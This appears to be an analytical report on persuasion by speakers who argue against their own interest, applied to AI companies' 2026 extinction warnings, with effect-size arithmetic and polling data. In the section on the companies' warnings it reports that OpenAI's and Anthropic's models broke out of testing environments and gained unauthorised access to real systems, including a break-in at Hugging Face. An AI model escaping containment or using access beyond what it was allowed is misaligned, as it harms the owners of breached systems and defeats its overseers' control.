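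Most experiments on speakers used very few messages. Walster and her colleagues used one criminal as the speaker, and Wood used one man, Jim H. Hovland and Weiss were unusual in using four topics. By Kumkale and colleagues' calculation, the trusted source's advantage ranged from 0.03 for the future of cinemas to 0.83 for atomic submarines, so an experiment on a single topic could have suggested a large effect or almost none.

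### What a 1960s experiment could detect

In half of the data sets that Kumkale and colleagues collected, the two groups together had fewer than 60 people, or about 30 each. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. With 30 in each, the smallest effect she can reliably detect is about 0.72. A *d* of 0.35 requires about 130 people per group, a *d* of 0.2 about 390 and a *d* of 0.1 about 1,570.

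| People in each group | Chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.2 | Chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.35 | Smallest observed *d* that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 27% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 29% | 70% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 81% | Over 99% | 0.14 |

The last column shows how small experiments exaggerate. If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment with 30 people in each group can reach significance only by overestimating it at least two and a half times. The significant results would average about 0.63, the same size as Wilson and Sherrell's overall figure. Their figure is therefore compatible with a much smaller effect, though this doesn't prove that the true effect is 0.2, since real studies differ in size and in what they test.

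The larger experiments support the same conclusion. In the 14 data sets with at least 100 people, the trusted source's average advantage was 0.22. All 14 covered subjects on which people probably already had an opinion, so this average is a better guide to familiar controversies than to new dangers.

Other psychology research is similar in this respect. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, well under half of the original results held up, and the effects were generally smaller (Davis-Stober, 2025, *How can we make sound replication decisions*). Larger samples are still uncommon. The studies O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed had a median of 161 participants, but detecting a typical effect requires about 780.

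Many participants in the early studies were students. The psychologist David Sears argued in 1986 that students have less settled attitudes than older adults, so experiments on them exaggerate how easily people change their minds. That fits the larger effects Kumkale and colleagues found among people without opinions. On reluctant speakers, though, Herne and colleagues' Finnish experiment found much the same small disadvantage among students as in the national sample.

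Many studies also use ratings of the speaker as a stand-in for opinion, though *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on AI-written messages, warns that the two can differ. Of the 14 experiments in Simmonds and colleagues' review, 7 measured only how credible or useful people found a source or its message, so even the review's modest figure of 0.2 may overstate how far experts changed beliefs.

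*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports an experiment that compared a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines with a persuasive one. How trustworthy people found each message depended on their prior views of the vaccines, but the messages did not differ significantly in their effect on intentions to get vaccinated, regardless of those views.

### From effect sizes to survey answers

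An effect size is easier to judge as a change in a poll. Suppose people's worry about a product follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point tells a pollster they are worried. The table shows how many percentage points the share who say they are worried would rise if everyone's worry increased by a given *d*.

| Effect (*d*) | If 20% were worried before | If 50% were | If 80% were |
|---|---|---|---|
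| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.63 | 22 | 24 | 13 |

A credibility effect of a given size changes the most minds when opinion is evenly divided, because more people are then close to switching sides. It changes fewer when most people are already worried.

A real poll would show a smaller change than an experiment, because everyone in an experiment receives the message. Roughly half of Americans heard about Frances Haugen's allegations. If half of the public hears a warning, an effect of 0.2 on an evenly divided question raises the share who agree with the warning by about 4 points rather than 8. If half of that effect fades within a month, the increase falls to about 2 points. Two polls of 1,000 people each must differ by more than 4 points for the change to be clearly more than chance. A warning could therefore persuade several million adults in a large country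 without any single pair of polls showing a clear change.

### A range for arguing against interest

On a subject people already have views about, a speaker who argues against his own interest probably has an advantage of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations over one who stands to gain from the message. At best, arguing against his interest should turn a distrusted speaker into a trusted one, a difference of about 0.24 to 0.33 on such subjects. The lower end of the range allows for publication bias and for listeners who never notice what the speaker is giving up. On an evenly divided question, the range amounts to 4 to 12 percentage points among people who receive the message. The gain could be larger on an unfamiliar subject.

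A reluctant speaker is probably about as persuasive as a neutral one, though an effect anywhere from *d* = −0.2 to 0.1 would be unsurprising. The experiments that included a neutral speaker found either no significant difference or a disadvantage for the reluctant one. In Finland, that disadvantage was a *d* of about 0.2 if the standard deviation of the ratings was 2.5.

Both ranges are judgments, because few experiments have compared a reluctant speaker with a neutral one, and the only large one, the Finnish experiment, didn't measure changes of opinion. Many experiments used a single invented speaker and described the sacrifice in a sentence or two. The effect could be larger than estimated here if a real sacrifice stays in the news for weeks, or smaller if people suspect it is a tactic.

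## How have the public and officials received AI companies' warnings so far?

Most Americans were already worried about AI when AI companies issued their warnings in autumn 2026, and polls show no clear rise in worry afterwards. About half of Americans think AI executives believe their own warnings, but about three-quarters have little or no trust in those executives. Officials and investors have argued mostly about who would gain from a slowdown.

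### What the companies said and did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

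On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years as a researcher at the two companies, said he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure probably includes many who scrolled past without reading them.

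Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was speaking against his own interest, since he still worked there, but he may have risked little because Anthropic's leaders say much the same about the dangers.

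On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new regulation in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). Late in the month OpenAI halted the release of a model. No frontier lab appears to have halted training since.

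The table lists what each act cost at the time.

| When (2026) | Act | Immediate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the break-outs and pause some evaluations | Embarrassment and some delay |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and warns the public | His job |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | None |
| 12–13 September | Four companies endorse a possible pause | None unless the pause happens |
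| Late September | OpenAI halts a model's release | Sales, for as long as the halt lasts |

Endorsing a possible pause is close to cheap talk. A company loses almost nothing by supporting a pause it expects the other companies or the government to block, and none of the four companies faced a penalty for carrying on. OpenAI's halt was a costlier signal, but a company that stops a release can keep training the model and sell it later. The cost depends on how long the delay lasts and how many customers switch to a competitor.

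Coxon's sacrifice is also hard to measure. People who leave AI companies can often keep shares they have already earned, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. People who resigned earlier gave up very different amounts. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, but he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity, because somebody without serious worries would probably have signed.

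### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

Most Americans distrust the executives who issued the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Distrust was also common before the September warnings. In a poll that Euronews (2026) reported in August, about 75% of respondents said they distrusted Amodei, and about as many distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did relatively well, but 65% still distrusted him.

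People can distrust a speaker in general and still think he means a particular warning. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

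If the two polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans both distrust AI leaders and think their warnings are sincere, because 50% and 74% add up to 124%. Reporting bias isn't the main problem for these people. They may think executives are honestly mistaken, or right about the danger but the wrong people to manage it.

The poll doesn't show why people thought the warnings were sincere. Some may have reasoned that a company wouldn't criticize its own product without cause, while others may have found the warnings plausible because they already feared AI. The question about marketing also doesn't cover another ulterior motive: the companies might want rules that hold back their competitors.

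The warnings were probably not very surprising either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anyone who remembered that would have expected Amodei to warn about AI, and the unexpected-position effect depends on listeners expecting the speaker to take a different position.

### Who was already worried?

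Most people were already concerned about AI's threat to humanity before the warnings. In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose such a threat. In Britain, YouGov found that 75% were concerned, including 29% who were very concerned. In the Quinnipiac poll the following September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The polls' wording differs too much to show whether concern rose or fell.

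A warning can raise concern less when most people are already worried. By the arithmetic of the previous section, an effect of *d* = 0.2 would raise the share who are worried from 80% to about 85%, and only among people who hear the warning.

More voters feared AI than treated it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. A warning could therefore succeed by making people act on fears they already have. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. That doesn't show the issue had become urgent, because people can prefer a policy without basing their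 vote on it.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon warned mainly about companies building systems they couldn't control, so his warning didn't address the majority's greater concern.

How many people want a pause depends on the question, as the table shows.

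| Poll | Choices offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | AI is "good enough" and development should pause, or development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
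| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for American AI companies, including stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Nearly half of people chose a pause in AI development when they had no intermediate option, while 30% wanted to stop it when they could choose to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Legislators who want to know what the public would accept should check a poll's wording before relying on its percentages.

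Worry about AI was common in both parties, though more so among Democrats. In the Associated Press poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

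The parties also differed before the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI and 40% somewhat concerned, compared with 28% and 50% of Republicans. So the parties differed mostly in how strongly people felt.

Warnings about AI have a better starting point than warnings about climate change did. Identity-protective cognition should matter most once a belief has become a sign of group membership, and beliefs about AI haven't clearly become one. In the Associated Press poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Most Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast, even though President Trump opposed a slowdown. That could change if he kept campaigning on the issue.

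### Did the warnings change opinion?

There is little sign that the warnings changed public opinion. Polls can show a change only if the pollster asks the same question before and after, so the table shows results for two repeated questions, one of which Quinnipiac asked three times.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% more harm, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
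| The same question (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% more harm, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 50% more concerned, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |

Only the second row compares opinion before and after the September warnings, and it shows little change. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's margin was similar, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large rise is unlikely, but a rise of 2 or 3 points is possible, and one round of warnings may not achieve more than that.

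The question is also a poor test of these warnings because it is about people's day-to-day lives, and someone who became afraid of extinction might still expect AI to help with her work next week. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test if pollsters repeated it after the next major warning.

Opinion had moved much more in the previous year. Between April 2025 and March 2026, before Coxon resigned or Amodei called for a slower pace, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings, but that rise could have begun months earlier.

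Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to attribute to the warnings. The companies spoke up after the summer's break-outs, which may have caused both the warnings and any new worry. Quinnipiac interviewed people after both the break-outs and the warnings, so its poll can't separate their effects. Impressive new models, arguments over data centres and the midterm election campaign were also in the news.

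The break-outs also make it hard to separate the warning from its evidence, because the public learned about them partly through announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, which were admissions against the companies' own interest. OpenAI's admission may have been a small one, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, and the story would probably have come out anyway.

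It is also possible that the warnings worked but something else hid the effect. CBS reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and news of such advances could have offset some new worry. To find out, a pollster would need to have questioned the same people in August and October and asked which events they had heard about.

### A talk at Harvard

A small survey measured opinion immediately before and after a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning about AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions.

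In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

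People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This result fits the finding that persuasion works best on people who haven't formed an opinion, though the drop among experts comes from only two people. It also shows that a warning can move newcomers even when the speaker sacrifices nothing. Soares's job is to warn about AI, so his position couldn't have surprised anyone.

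A national audience may not respond the same way. The attendees chose to come to an event with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50%, compared with about 16% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who did may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up a month later, by which time roughly half of the change might have faded. Kestin, the moderator, and Soares, the speaker, were also evaluating their own event.

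The survey couldn't test whether the messenger matters, because everyone heard the same man. Researchers could test this by randomly attributing the same warning to an executive who is still selling AI, a researcher who has resigned or a university scientist, and telling only some readers what the speaker had given up.

### How officials and investors reacted

According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. He also dismissed the warnings about human extinction. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, called the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

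That suspicion is reasonable because a joint pause hurts a leading company much less than stopping alone. The leader keeps its position if every company stops for six months, but if it stops alone, its competitors have that time to catch up. Support for a joint pause is therefore weak evidence that a company is frightened, much as a gas company's support for a carbon price is weak evidence that it worries about the climate.

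The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but noted that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker mainly objected to a few people controlling intelligence. A bigger sacrifice by Anthropic might not win over critics like him, because they already believe the company means what it says.

Some critics have interests of their own. Olson lists Nadella and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, among the business leaders who favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and a serious slowdown might lead the American government to restrict them. A listener who discounts Amodei's warning because of what Anthropic might gain should also discount objections from people whose businesses depend on cheap AI.

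Anthropic's finances made its motives harder to judge. In the week after Amodei's essay, the company was expected to file for a share offering that would raise $100 billion and value it at $2 trillion. A warning that its product might destroy humanity could deter investors, but it could also persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful. American law also gives a company selling shares a reason to be open about risks.

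An essay can be costly at that scale. If a pause would cut Anthropic's value by 5%, or $100 billion, and the essay made a pause 2 percentage points more likely, the essay would have cost shareholders an expected $2 billion, unless they thought a pause would protect the company's lead. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the four companies endorsed a possible pause, so investors seem to have taken a slowdown seriously. The dip is weak evidence that they thought AI was dangerous, since a slowdown would hurt profits either way.

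In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of the president's handling of the issue and 31% approved. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March. The UMass poll came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, so earlier events probably explain more of the rise. People's general opinion of Trump may also have shaped their answers.

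The warnings were most useful to politicians who already agreed with them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Independent checks might have reassured the doubters, but people disagreed about who was independent. Anthropic suggested METR, which evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as a possible outside evaluator. Sceptics in the industry objected that METR had financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Olson reported that some well-connected people in Washington were considering setting up their own evaluators.
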